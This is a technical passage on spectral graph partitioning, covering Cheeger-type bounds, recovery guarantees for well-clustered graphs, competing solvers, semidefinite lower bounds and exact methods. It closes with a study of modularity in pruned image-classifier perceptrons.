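The trees joined along a path do not depend on such a balance, but the path must be long. As the graph grows, more and more of its eigenvalues approach zero. Kwok, Lau and colleagues proved in *Improved Cheeger's Inequality* that spectral partitioning stays within a constant factor of the minimum conductance if, for some fixed k, the k-th eigenvalue remains above a positive constant. A network with six equally wide, fully connected layers and equal weights meets this condition at any width, because its third eigenvalue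 is always 0.69.

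## Rings and well-separated clusters: what can be guaranteed

On the trees joined along a path, even the best threshold cuts 16.5 times as many edges as necessary. Cheeger's inequality limits how badly a sweep cut can do, and it holds for every weighted graph. If φ is the Cheeger constant, the lowest conductance of any set of vertices, then

λ_2/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ_2)

and the sweep cut along the second eigenvector always finds a set with a conductance of at most √(2λ_2).

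The left side takes one line to prove. The division with conductance φ has an n-cut of at most 2φ, and no two-way n-cut is below λ_2, so λ_2 ≤ 2φ. Mahoney (2016) points out in *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* that a single eigenvalue, which a computer finds quickly, is therefore enough to guarantee that none of the exponentially many divisions has a conductance below λ_2/2. In the six-neuron network with equal cross-weights, φ and λ_2/2 are both 0.091.

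The right side needs an argument about thresholds. Mahoney gives it for graphs whose vertices all have the same degree, and the same steps work for any weight graph if each vertex counts in proportion to its degree:

1. Add a constant to the eigenvector y so that the vertices with positive entries hold at most half of the total volume, and so do those with negative entries. This leaves the differences y_i − y_j alone and can only increase Σ d_i y_i², so the Rayleigh quotient does not rise. Then rescale y so that the squares of its smallest and largest entries add up to 1.
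2. Pick a threshold t at random between those two entries, with probability density 2|t|. Thresholds far from zero are therefore more likely.
3. Vertex i ends up on the side with less volume with probability at least y_i², so the expected volume of that side is at least Σ d_i y_i².
4. The threshold separates vertices i and j with probability at most |y_i − y_j| (|y_i| + |y_j|). Summing over the edges and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected cut is at most √(2λ_2) times Σ d_i y_i².

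The expected cut is therefore at most √(2λ_2) times the expected volume of the smaller side, so at least one threshold gives a cut at most √(2λ_2) times the volume of its smaller side. The sweep cut checks every threshold, so it finds a partition that meets this bound.

These steps do not require y to be an exact eigenvector. Any vector that satisfies the balance condition and has quotient R gives a cut with conductance at most √(2R), so approximate eigenvectors from the Lanczos method are good enough.

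### The ring

In a ring of 100 vertices, each vertex has two edges of weight 1, so the total volume is 200. The best division into two groups cuts the ring into two arcs of 50 vertices. It cuts 2 edges and each side has a volume of 100, so the n-cut is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The relaxed value is the second eigenvalue, 1 − cos(2π/100), or 0.00197, which is about a twentieth of the true minimum.

The discrepancy comes from squaring the differences. A partition jumps from 1 to −1 across each of two edges, so its squared differences sum to 2 × 2² = 8. For a vector that descends from 1 to −1 in 50 equal steps on each side of the ring, the sum is only 100 × 0.04² = 0.16. This vector's values are also less spread out, so the quotient falls by less than a factor of 50, from 0.04 to 0.0024. The eigenvector, a cosine wave that goes once around the ring, lowers the quotient a little further.

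Yet the sweep cut finds the best partition. The wave falls steadily on both sides of its peak, so the vertices with the 50 highest entries always form an arc. The relaxation gap is 0.038 and the rounding loss is zero. In a ring of 1,000 vertices, the relaxed value is 200 times lower than the true minimum, and the sweep cut is still optimal. A large relaxation gap therefore does not mean that spectral clustering has returned a bad partition.

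The ring's conductance is 0.02, and Cheeger's inequality places it between 0.001 and 0.063. The upper bound is about π times the true value for a ring of any length, so no general theorem can replace the square root in that bound with something much smaller. From the two bounds alone, the sweep cut could be 64 times worse than the best cut.

A layered network with one input and one output, joined by two separate strands of 49 hidden neurons each, is a ring of 100 vertices. Its best partition is not unique, because cutting any of the 50 pairs of opposite edges gives the minimum n-cut of 0.04. One of these cuts separates the first half of the layers from the second, and another separates the two strands. The second and third eigenvalues are equal, so the software may return an eigenvector that is a wave with its peak anywhere on the ring, and an analyst could get either division from the same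 network.

### What a higher eigenvalue adds

The eigenvector of the ring changes gradually because a second, equally cheap wave exists, shifted by a quarter turn. If λ_3 is much larger than λ_2, no such rival exists and the eigenvector must be nearly flat on each of two groups. Kwok and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They prove that the second eigenvector is close to a vector with at most 2k + 1 distinct values when λ_k is much larger than λ_2, and that the sweep cut's conductance is at most

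10√2 × k × λ_2 / √λ_k

for every k ≥ 2. The algorithm computes only the second eigenvector, and the higher eigenvalue appears only in the analysis.

For a fixed λ_k, this bound shrinks in proportion to λ_2 instead of its square root, but the constant is large. With k = 3, it is tighter than Cheeger's inequality only if λ_3 is more than 900 times λ_2. If λ_2 is 0.0001 and λ_3 is 0.5, Cheeger's inequality guarantees a cut with conductance at most 0.014, and the improved bound lowers this to 0.006. In the network with six equally wide, fully connected layers, λ_2 is 0.19 and λ_3 is 0.69, less than four times as large. The improved bound is then 9.7, which is uninformative because conductance never exceeds 1, while Cheeger's inequality gives 0.62. The cut between the third and fourth layers has a conductance of 0.2. For such networks, the theorem's constant factor is about 100.

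On the ring, √λ_k grows roughly in proportion to k, so a larger k does not improve the bound of Kwok and colleagues. They use the ring to show that their bound is optimal up to a constant for every k.

### Twelve groups

With more than two groups, the natural counterpart of φ is the largest term in the n-cut, which is the share of the worst group's edge weight that leaves the group. Let ρ(k) be the lowest possible value of this term when the network is split into k groups. The minimum n-cut lies between ρ(k) and k × ρ(k).

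Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, proved that every graph has k disjoint groups whose shares are all at most O(k²)√λ_k. These groups need not cover the whole graph. For a full partition, they state a bound of O(k³)√λ_k. In both cases, the largest share is at least λ_k/2.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm starts from the same k coordinates as ordinary spectral clustering, but compares only the directions in which the points lie. The squared lengths of the points, weighted by degree, add up to k, and their components along any single direction contribute exactly 1 to that total. The points therefore cannot all concentrate in fewer than k directions, which makes it possible to find k groups. Instead of using k-means, the algorithm divides the space at random, then sweeps through the points in each region by length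 to produce the final groups. Lee and colleagues left open whether k-means itself has such a guarantee.

The bounds are much better with fewer groups than eigenvalues. There are always k disjoint groups whose shares are at most O(√(λ_2k log k)), where λ_2k is the 2k-th eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues use a family of graphs called noisy hypercubes to show that some dependence on k is unavoidable.

Kwok and colleagues also have a version for k groups, with a bound of O(l k⁶) λ_k/√λ_l for any l above k. For twelve groups, the table shows how small the eigenvalues must be for each bound to fall below 1, which is the share for a group with no internal edges. The constants in the theorems are unspecified, so the table sets each to 1 and uses natural logarithms.

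| Guarantee at k = 12 | Bound on the largest share | Below 1 only if |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, full partition | 1,728 √λ_12 | λ_12 < 0.0000003 |
| Lee and colleagues, disjoint groups | 144 √λ_12 | λ_12 < 0.00005 |
| Lee and colleagues, disjoint groups, 24 eigenvalues | 1.6 √λ_24 | λ_24 < 0.40 |
| Kwok and colleagues, l = 13 | 39 million × λ_12/√λ_13 | λ_12/√λ_13 < 0.00000003 |

Only the third row leaves much room for λ_24, and its groups may omit part of the network. Adding the leftover vertices to the largest group can raise that group's share by a factor of up to 11. λ_24 would then have to be below about 0.003.

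The ring shows how loose these bounds can be. Its best partition into 12 groups consists of arcs of 8 or 9 vertices, with an n-cut of 1.44 and a largest share of 0.125. The eigenvalue λ_12 is 0.070, and the bound for a full partition is 458.

An n-cut near 9 for twelve groups means that the groups lose, on average, three quarters of their edge weight to other groups. If this is close to the minimum, every partition into twelve groups has at least one group that loses a share of about 0.75 or more. Any correct upper bound on the largest share must then lie above about 0.75, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because no share can exceed 1, so better constants could hardly help. The theorems would be informative only if the algorithm had missed a far better partition, in which case a tiny λ_12 would prove that one exists.

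### Graphs with a gap in the eigenvalues

The guarantees so far concern the cost of a partition. A researcher who wants to interpret the groups also needs to know whether they contain the right neurons, and this question only makes sense if the graph has a clear set of groups to find. *Partitioning Well-Clustered Graphs*, by Peng, Sun and Zanetti, expresses this condition as a ratio:

Υ = λ_(k+1) / ρ(k)

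where ρ(k) now refers to full partitions. A large Υ means that the graph divides into k groups with little weight between them, but not into k + 1. Any partition into k + 1 groups has a group whose share is at least λ_(k+1)/2.

In such a graph, the vector for each of the best groups is close to a combination of the first k eigenvectors. Scaled to length 1 as in the relaxation, this vector has a quotient equal to the group's share, which is at most ρ(k). The quotient is also an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared coefficients of the vector when it is written as a combination of eigenvectors. Eigenvalues after the first k are at least λ_(k+1), so the part of the vector outside the first k eigenvectors has squared length at most ρ(k)/λ_(k+1), or 1/Υ.

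The remaining step is to show that k-means finds the groups. Let α be the approximation factor of the k-means algorithm. *Partitioning Well-Clustered Graphs* proves that if Υ is at least of order k³, the volume by which each returned group differs from the corresponding best group is at most

2 × 10⁵ × k³ × α / Υ

times the volume of the best group. For twelve groups and α = 1, this drops below 100 percent only if Υ exceeds 350 million. *Improved Analysis of Spectral Algorithm for Clustering* (2019) improved on this result, and according to Macgregor and Sun its condition on Υ grows only in proportion to k.

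Macgregor and Sun removed the dependence on k altogether for groups whose volumes are between half and twice the average. If Υ is at least 2176(1 + α), the differences between the returned groups and the best groups have a total volume of at most

2176(1 + α) × vol(V) / Υ

The number of groups, k, cancels out of the analysis. The squared distances from the vertices to suitable centres sum to at most k/Υ. The centres of different groups lie in nearly perpendicular directions, each at a squared distance of about k/vol(V) from the origin. Putting some volume in the wrong groups therefore adds roughly k/vol(V) times that volume to the sum. Both this increase and the bound k/Υ are proportional to k.

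A misplaced neuron counts twice in the total, once for the group it is missing from and once for the group it has joined. With α = 1, the theorem starts to apply at Υ = 4,352, where up to half of the volume can therefore be in the wrong group. To guarantee that at most 5 percent is misplaced, Υ must be at least 43,520.

The factor α matters in practice. In the network with three channels, k-means merged two channels and split the third when it began from a bad starting point. The resulting sum of squared distances was many times the minimum, so α was large and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The proof also assumes that the k-means step weights each neuron by its degree, whereas ordinary k-means weights all neurons equally.

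### Hidden partitions in random graphs

Much weaker groups can be recoverable if the edges are drawn at random, as in the planted-partition model, where the graph has two hidden halves and edges within a half have a different probability from edges between the halves. Kwok and colleagues cite Boppana and Frank McSherry for algorithms that recover the halves with high probability when the two probabilities differ enough. These algorithms usually differ somewhat from the plain sweep cut.

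Suppose a graph has 1,818 vertices, as many as in the standard perceptron, with an edge probability of 0.5 inside the halves and 0.35 between them. A vertex then has on average 136 more neighbours in its own half than in the other, with a standard deviation of about 21, so almost every vertex has a clear majority of its neighbours in its own half. But the hidden partition has an n-cut of 0.82, not far below the value of 1 for a random division, and the ratio Υ is only about 2.3, far below 4,352.

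The planted-partition theorem assumes independent random edges, which largely cancel out in the sums that determine the eigenvectors. *Partitioning Well-Clustered Graphs* does not assume independence, so its results hold even if an adversary has placed the edges between groups. For example, a small part of one group may have most of its neighbours in another. Training does not produce independent weights, and a layered network has no edges within a layer, even between neurons of the same group. The planted-partition theorem therefore does not apply directly to such a network, but it does show that an algorithm can recover some structures whose n-cut is close to k − 1.

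Kwok and colleagues also describe a condition, proposed by Yonatan Bilu and Nathan Linial, that does not require random edges. A graph is γ-stable if its best cut remains the best when each edge weight changes by a factor of up to γ. The ring is not γ-stable for any γ above 1, because a slight change to two edges determines which of the 50 tied partitions is best.

### How separate the groups of a trained network would have to be

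In a network with connections only between adjacent layers, reversing the signs of an eigenvector on every second layer gives another eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is 2 − λ instead of λ. Half of the eigenvalues are therefore at most 1, so λ_13 cannot exceed 1 in any network with at least 26 neurons. This makes it possible to compare networks with the requirement of Macgregor and Sun:

| Graph | Groups | Largest share leaving a group | λ_(k+1) | Υ |
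|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six neurons, equal cross-weights | 2 | 0.091 | 1 | 11 |
| Three channels of three neurons | 3 | 0.0099 | 1 | 101 |
| Eight layers of 256 with two one-to-one bottlenecks | 3 | 0.0019 | 0.50 | about 260 |
| Random graph with hidden halves | 2 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 2.3 |
| Twelve groups, if the minimum n-cut is 9 | 12 | at least 0.75 | at most 1 | at most 1.3 |
| Smallest Υ the theorem accepts, with α = 1 | any | – | – | 4,352 |

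The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The first two networks fall far short of it, yet their eigenvectors show the groups clearly. The network with bottlenecks would meet the condition if its one-to-one connections had a weight of about 0.06 instead of 1.

For twelve groups, the requirement allows at most 0.023 percent of each group's edge weight to go to other groups, which puts the n-cut below 0.003. In the perceptron before pruning, a group of average volume has about 67,000 edge ends. If all edges had the same weight, at most 15 of these could lead to other groups.

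At an n-cut near 9, the part of the theory that holds for every Υ gives only a weak guarantee. With Υ at 1.3, up to three quarters of the squared length of a group's vector may lie outside the span of the twelve eigenvectors that k-means uses. K-means may therefore lack most of the information about the best groups, and we can't determine from these theorems whether it does.

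## Stronger solvers on the same graphs

General theorems give almost no information about a graph whose best twelve groups have an n-cut near 9. But a researcher can run a second method on the same graph and compare the results without knowing the best partition. If the second method finds a partition with a lower n-cut than the spectral partition, the rounding loss is at least the difference between the two n-cuts. If it proves a lower bound above the relaxed value, the relaxation gap is at least the difference between that bound and the relaxed value.

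### Other ways to round the same eigenvectors

A computer can try every partition of a graph with 15 vertices. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Discretize Relaxed Solution of Spectral Clustering via A Non-Heuristic Algorithm*, did this for five graphs built from images of handwritten digits. The usual k-means rounding found the best partition of the graph with 11 vertices. On the graphs with 12, 13, 14 and 15 vertices, the n-cut of its partition was 8.7, 3.5, 3.5 and 1.7 percent above the minimum.

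Zhang and Li also used eleven larger data sets, mostly of images. Each item is a vertex with edges to about ten of the items most similar to it, and the number of groups equals the number of known classes. They compared k-means with five other methods, four of which start from the same eigenvectors. The table shows seven of the data sets.

| Data set | Vertices | Groups | Relaxed value | N-cut, k-means | Lowest n-cut found | Excess of k-means |
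|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRA | 1,799 | 12 | 0.0021 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0% |
| USPS | 9,298 | 10 | 0.054 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.1% |
| ORL | 400 | 40 | 2.42 | 3.37 | 3.34 | 0.7% |
| YALE | 165 | 15 | 1.29 | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.5% |
| COIL20 | 1,440 | 20 | 0.049 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 1.6% |
| Fashion | 10,000 | 10 | 0.044 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 4.8% |
| UMIST | 575 | 20 | 0.195 | 0.708 | 0.629 | 12.7% |

On the other four data sets, the excess is at most 0.4 percent. A common variant of the rounding step scales each vertex's coordinates to length 1 before running k-means. This raises the n-cut from 0.0041 to 0.0176 on the SEGMENT data set but gives the lowest value on UMIST.

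Zhang and Li's method looks for a partition close to the eigenvectors, but adds a term for the slope of the n-cut objective, multiplied by a constant η. The normalized Laplacian multiplies each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the extra term scales eigenvector i by 1 − ηλ_i. No eigenvalue exceeds 2, so at the recommended η = 0.001 no eigenvector changes by more than 0.2 percent. Any large improvement at that setting probably comes from the method's search, which moves one vertex at a time to the best group. In Zhang and Li's results, another method is slightly ahead on UMIST and Fashion, although they write that theirs has the lowest value on every data set.

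These small differences do not prove that the spectral partitions are nearly optimal. Methods that use the same eigenvectors share their defects, and on the trees joined along a path, no rounding rule could recover the better cut. The relaxed values are loose enough to allow a large error of this kind. On COIL20, the best partition could have a cut value anywhere from 0.049 to 0.237.

Only one method ignores the eigenvectors. It minimizes the n-cut directly from an arbitrary starting partition. It did at least as well as k-means on the five small graphs, but on MSRA its n-cut was 1.46, nearly 500 times that of k-means, so it is not a useful check on large graphs. The eigenvectors apparently provide a starting point that local improvements alone cannot reach.

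### Kernel k-means

Inderjit Dhillon, Yuqiang Guan and Brian Kulis developed a better way to work on the n-cut directly. It rests on the fact that the n-cut is itself a k-means objective for a suitable choice of points. Give vertex i a weight equal to its degree d_i, and place it at a point φ_i such that

φ_i · φ_j = A_ij / (d_i d_j), plus σ/d_i if i = j

Let S be the sum of squared distances from the points to the weighted means of their groups, with each vertex counted according to its degree. Then for every partition of n vertices into k groups,

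n-cut = S + k − σ(n − k)

The last two terms are the same for all partitions, so lowering S lowers the n-cut by the same amount. The algorithm needs only the inner products, not the coordinates. It moves from one actual partition to another, so it involves no relaxation, but it guarantees only a local optimum. The result is therefore sensitive to the starting partition, and *Kernel Cuts* (2015) notes that Dhillon and colleagues use the spectral relaxation to get one.

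Such points exist only if σ is large enough, and for a layered network, with edges only between adjacent layers, σ must be at least 1. With σ this large, the algorithm can get stuck. Suppose two groups have equal volume and equal internal weight. A neuron moves from one to the other only if the share of its weight that goes to the other group exceeds the share that goes to its own by more than σ. With σ = 1 this can never happen, so the algorithm would return the partition it started with. A smaller σ lets neurons move, but a round may then raise the n-cut.

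Feiping Nie and colleagues avoid this problem with coordinate descent, which moves one vertex at a time and computes the exact change in the n-cut. *Expander Hierarchies for Normalized Cuts on Graphs* (Hanauer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method consistently gave the best results among the three spectral methods that Nie and colleagues compared. But the program used more than 330 gigabytes of memory on one large citation network, and it does not let the user fix the number of groups.

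*A Greedy Strategy for Graph Cut* (2024) repeatedly merges two groups, in time nearly proportional to the number of data points. If every vertex starts in its own group, the n-cut equals the number of vertices, and each merge lowers it. The method never undoes a merge, so an early mistake remains in the final partition.

### Multilevel partitioners

Large graphs usually call for a multilevel method, which works in three steps:

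1. Merge neighbouring vertices repeatedly until the graph is small.
2. Partition the small graph.
3. Undo the merges level by level, moving vertices between groups wherever this improves the partition.

METIS and KaHiP, two widely used programs of this type, minimize the cut between groups of nearly equal size. Graclus, by Dhillon and colleagues, targets the n-cut and uses kernel k-means in the third step. *GANC* (2011) describes a method of the same form that partitions the small graph by growing regions outward. The method needs little computation because the most demanding work is done on a small graph, but a bad merge can keep it from finding a good cut.

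XCut, a program by Hanauer and colleagues, merges vertices more carefully. It runs a random walk on the graph. If the walk's position soon depends little on where it started, the graph has no cut of low conductance. Otherwise, a sweep cut along the values of the walk finds such a cut, and the program splits the graph there and continues with the parts. It then merges each well-connected piece into a single vertex and repeats the process on the merged graph until only one vertex remains. The levels form a tree with the original vertices as leaves. Removing k − 1 edges from the tree gives k groups, which XCut improves by moving vertices between them.

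Earlier algorithms found the splits by computing maximum flows, the most that can pass through the edges from one part of the graph to another. Flow methods have the better guarantee. To leave only pieces with a conductance of at least φ, the best of them cuts about φm of the m edges, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the bound for random walks is √φ × m. Hanauer and colleagues trace this square root to Cheeger's inequality. But flows are slow to compute. One implementation that Hanauer and colleagues cite needed almost five minutes for a graph with 100,000 edges, a quarter as many as the standard perceptron has before pruning.

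Hanauer and colleagues ran XCut, Graclus, METIS and KaHiP on 50 graphs, dividing each into 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 groups. The table gives the geometric mean of the n-cuts over all seven group counts.

| Type of graph | Number | Vertices | XCut | Graclus | METIS | KaHiP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation networks | 9 | 226,000–1.1 million | 0.07 | 1.42 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Social networks | 7 | 404,000–4 million | 0.25 | 3.43 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
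| Finite-element meshes | 2 | 78,000–100,000 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Fluid simulation | 1 | 17,000 | 4.61 | 3.44 | 3.51 | 3.15 |
| Random graph | 1 | 14,000 | 13.37 | 12.08 | 12.01 | 11.94 |
| All, except cases with an n-cut of 0 | 50 | 1,300–6.7 million | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

On citation networks, Graclus's partitions have normalized cuts twenty times as large as XCut's. An established solver can therefore miss the best partition by a wide margin even when it optimizes the right quantity. However, the twentyfold figure compares geometric means, which give great weight to very small values. On seven graphs that Dhillon and colleagues had used, XCut's advantage shrinks to about 20 percent (0.90 against 1.11 for Graclus).

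The random graph is the most informative case for neural networks. A random partition into k groups has an n-cut of about k − 1, and the geometric mean of k − 1 over the seven values of k is 13.4. XCut did no better than this, and the other three programs did only 10 to 11 percent better. Untrained perceptrons also have n-cuts only slightly below the chance level, so they look much more like this graph than like a social network, and XCut's large gains on other graphs are no reason to expect similar gains on perceptrons.

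Hanauer and colleagues left ordinary spectral clustering out of their tests because it needs too much memory on graphs with millions of vertices. Instead, they compared their results with published values for a spectral method by Zhiqiang Zhao and colleagues, which first shrinks the graph while preserving its most important eigenvectors. With 30 groups, the geometric mean of the n-cuts was 1.64 for this method, 1.46 for XCut and 3.06 for Graclus. Dhillon and colleagues had found Graclus better than a spectral method on their graphs, so the ranking depends on the graphs and on how the spectral method is implemented.

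### Better lower bounds

A better partition reveals rounding loss, but the relaxation gap can only be measured from below. Semidefinite programming provides higher lower bounds. For a given partition, let Z be the matrix with entries

Z_ij = √(d_i d_j) / vol(X) if i and j are both in group X, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying each entry of Z by the matching entry of the normalized Laplacian and adding up the products gives the n-cut. The spectral relaxation still requires Z to be symmetric, to have no negative eigenvalues, to have a diagonal that adds up to k, and to leave the vector with entries √d_i unchanged. Eric Xing and Michael Jordan proposed a semidefinite relaxation in 2003. Such a relaxation also requires that no entry of Z is negative, as *Certifying Global Optimality of Graph Cuts via Semidefinite Relaxation* (2018) explains for both the ratio cut and the n-cut.

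That requirement closes the gap in the six-neuron network with uneven cross-connections. The second eigenvector is 1.20 on one output and −1.20 on the other, so the entry of Z for this pair is proportional to 1 − 1.20² = −0.44. Forbidding negative entries raises the lower bound from 0.165 to 0.182, which is the optimal n-cut.

On the ring of 100 vertices, requiring nonnegative entries leaves the bound at the second eigenvalue. Two waves share that eigenvalue, and averaging their matrices gives Z_ij = (1 + cos θ_ij)/100, where θ_ij is the angle between vertices i and j. These entries are all nonnegative, so the constraint does not exclude this solution. The triangle inequalities in the relaxation by Arora, Rao and Vazirani do exclude it. On a large circle, the squared distance to a point two steps away is almost four times the squared distance to a point one step away, and the triangle inequality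 allows it to be at most twice as large.

A higher bound also makes it possible to check a particular partition. *Certifying Global Optimality of Graph Cuts* proves that a partition has the lowest possible n-cut if the connections within its groups are strong enough compared with those between them. *Distribution free optimality intervals for clustering* (2021) addresses whether a quite different partition could be equally good, which matters more to someone interpreting the groups. It considers all relaxed solutions whose objective value is no higher than that of the partition found, and bounds how far they can be from it. On the ring, such a bound could not be small, because 50 different partitions are tied.

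The drawback is the size of Z. For the perceptron with 1,818 neurons, Z has 3.3 million entries, each with its own inequality. *Suboptimality bounds for trace-bounded SDPs* (2024) presents a solver, SDPLR+, that saves memory by storing a large matrix as a product of thin ones. One of its tests computes lower bounds for a version of conductance that requires each side to hold at least a chosen share of the volume.

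For bisection, Boppana's algorithm computes a semidefinite bound using only eigenvalues. It gives each vertex i a number x_i, which is 1 or −1 in an actual bisection, and adds a term d_i(x_i² − 1) to the cut, where d_i is a free number, not the degree. The term is zero for every actual bisection, so it affects only relaxed solutions, and the algorithm chooses the d_i that make the lower bound as high as possible. Schuster and Liśkiewicz proved that the result always equals the bound from a semidefinite program by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, although Boppana's method has n variables and the semidefinite program has n².

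The equivalence has a consequence for random graphs with two hidden halves, where the edge probability is α ln n / n within each half and β ln n / n between them. No algorithm can recover the halves exactly if (√α − √β)² is below 2, and Boppana's algorithm succeeds with high probability whenever it is above 2. With 1,818 vertices and β = 1, a vertex at this threshold has on average about 22 neighbours in its own half and 4 in the other.

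### Exact solutions

Exact methods now handle graphs with a few hundred vertices. Gupte, Siebenhofer and Wiegele (2024), in *Edge expansion of a graph*, minimize the number of edges cut divided by the number of vertices on the smaller side. This ratio is the same as conductance, except that it measures the size of a side by its number of vertices instead of its volume.

They split the problem by the size of the smaller side. For each size, a semidefinite program gives a lower bound, and simulated annealing, a randomized search that sometimes accepts worse solutions, gives an upper bound. They discard every size whose lower bound is at or above the best value found. Each remaining size becomes a maximum cut problem, which they solve by branch and bound, a method that repeatedly divides the possible cuts into smaller sets and discards any set whose bound rules out a better solution.

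Fixing the size tightens the bounds considerably. On one graph with 37 vertices, the optimum is 1, and the second eigenvalue of D − A gives a lower bound of 0.45. A strengthened semidefinite program raises this to 0.64, and solving a separate program for each size raises it to exactly 1. Part of this improvement comes from rounding the number of cut edges up to a whole number, which would not work with the weights of a trained network.

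Gupte and colleagues also tried Dinkelbach's method, which starts from a guess γ and minimizes the cut minus γ times the size of the smaller side. If the minimum is negative, the division that achieves it has a ratio lower than γ, and that ratio becomes the next guess. If the minimum is zero, γ is the optimal ratio. They compared both methods with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The table shows five of their 67 graphs, with times in seconds.

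| Graph | Vertices | Edges | Lower bound before the search | Optimum | Split by size | Dinkelbach | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope "grevlex-12" | 79 | 584 | 3.33 | 3.92 | 1,316 | 11,862 | 8,625 |
| Football games | 115 | 613 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 400 | 26 | 31 |
| Random polytope, sparser | 278 | 5,132 | 8.69 | 9.92 | 31,125 | failed | unsolved |
| Random polytope, denser | 281 | 11,828 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 1,808 | failed | unsolved |
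| *C. elegans* metabolism | 453 | 2,025 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 2,383 | 828 | 5 |

The number of vertices poorly predicts how hard a graph is to solve. Gurobi solves the largest graph in five seconds because it has a very sparse cut, but needs more than two hours for a graph with 79 vertices. The two random polytopes have nearly the same number of vertices, but the denser one takes far less time. Before the search began, the semidefinite lower bounds were only 3.5 to 4.7 percent below the optimum on the six densest graphs of this type, compared with 12 to 18 percent on sparser ones with 164 or 189 vertices.

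Simulated annealing found the optimum on 64 of the 67 graphs, so most of the remaining time went into proving that no better partition exists. The annealing result is encouraging for anyone who only needs a good partition. For a network with a few hundred neurons, an n-cut that many different searches fail to improve may well be the minimum, but confirming this requires a lower bound.

Dinkelbach's method should also work for the n-cut with two groups. Because the n-cut depends on the product of the two volumes, each step becomes a maximum cut problem with no restriction on the sizes of the groups. This problem needs a method such as branch and bound, because minimum-cut algorithms cannot solve it. In practice, however, the solver that Gupte and colleagues used works best with whole numbers. It often failed when γ was a fraction with a large numerator and denominator, and trained weights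 have about seven significant digits. The problem would also have a weight for every pair of neurons, or 1.65 million weights for the perceptron. The perceptron's 1,818 neurons are already about four times as many as the exact methods can routinely handle.

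## Twelve clusters in trained image classifiers

A perceptron with 1,818 neurons is too large for exact solvers, so nobody knows its lowest possible n-cut. Without knowing that minimum, Filan and colleagues could still test whether spectral clustering finds a better partition in a trained network than in a copy with the same weights in random positions. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the first version of their study, divided each network into 4 groups and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. Seven of ten perceptrons trained to recognize handwritten digits had a lower n-cut than all their copies. The 2021 study, which replaced this version, uses 12 groups and 50 copies and adds convolutional networks.

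### Shuffling the weights

The main experiments use the standard perceptron with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Filan and colleagues trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the training images), then for another 20 while pruning it, gradually setting the smallest weights to zero until 90 percent of all weights were zero. They chose pruning because pressure to save connections may be a cause of modularity in living things. They trained some of the networks with dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't depend on any single neuron.

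A shuffled copy of a trained network has the same set of weights in each layer, including the zeros, but loses any groups that training created. Filan and colleagues clustered 50 shuffled copies of each trained network and counted how many had an n-cut at least as low as the original's. If none did, the p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02, the lowest possible with 50 copies.

The test only works on networks with many weights. In the six-neuron network with equal cross-weights, each layer has two weights of 1 and two of 0.1. These can be arranged in 36 ways, and six of them, including the original, give two strong groups with an n-cut of 0.182. The network would fail the test even though its two channels are clear, because one shuffle in six has the same n-cut. With tens of thousands of weights, such coincidences practically never happen.

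Shuffling also evens out the neurons' degrees. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in almost every image, so a trained network may give them much less weight than the central ones. In a shuffled copy, all pixels have about the same total weight. A trained network could therefore differ from its shuffled copies because its degrees are uneven, even if it has no groups.

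A common baseline in network science compares each edge weight with d_i d_j / vol(V), the average weight in a random graph with the same degrees. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) points out that this conflicts with the layered structure of a perceptron, where only adjacent layers have connections. Shuffling keeps that structure but does not preserve the degrees.

### Perceptrons trained on digits and clothing

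Each row of the table shows averages over five networks. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small images of clothing. The last two columns show the n-cut divided by 12, which is the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group.

| Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Standard deviation of shuffles | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, before pruning | 10.024 | 10.165 | 0.035 | 84% | 85% |
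| MNIST with dropout, before pruning | 9.97 | 10.30 | 0.11 | 83% | 86% |
| MNIST, pruned | 8.880 | 9.183 | 0.031 | 74% | 77% |
| MNIST with dropout, pruned | 8.350 | 9.247 | 0.039 | 70% | 77% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pruned | 8.687 | 9.032 | 0.035 | 72% | 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST with dropout, pruned | 8.110 | 9.131 | 0.041 | 68% | 76% |

In every row, all five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their copies, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Filan and colleagues found a similar pattern with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but not with 2. L1 and L2 regularization, which penalize large weights during training, had irregular effects.

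Untrained perceptrons have n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, and training and pruning on MNIST lower this by about 1.4. Shuffled copies of the pruned networks have an n-cut of 9.18, so about four fifths of the fall comes from the new set of weights, mainly from the zeros, and only a fifth (0.30) from their arrangement. With dropout, the arrangement accounts for almost half of the fall (0.90 out of 1.95).

Zeros lower the n-cut even when they are placed at random, because they leave each neuron with fewer connections. A neuron in the second hidden layer has 512 connections before pruning and about 51 afterwards. With so few connections, a neuron is more likely to have an unusually large share of its weight going to one group by chance, and the algorithm can assign it to that group.

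For pruned networks, Filan and colleagues also tried a stricter test that shuffles only the nonzero weights, which keeps the same pairs of neurons connected. In the representative networks they plot, the trained network still had the lower n-cut. The earlier version of the study gives results for individual networks divided into 4 groups. For MNIST with dropout, the average n-cut was 2.04 for ordinary shuffles, 1.91 for the stricter shuffles and 1.84 for the trained networks, so about two thirds of the advantage came from which connections survived pruning. Without dropout, the surviving connections gave no such advantage, and in nine of ten networks the stricter shuffles had a higher average n-cut than the ordinary ones.

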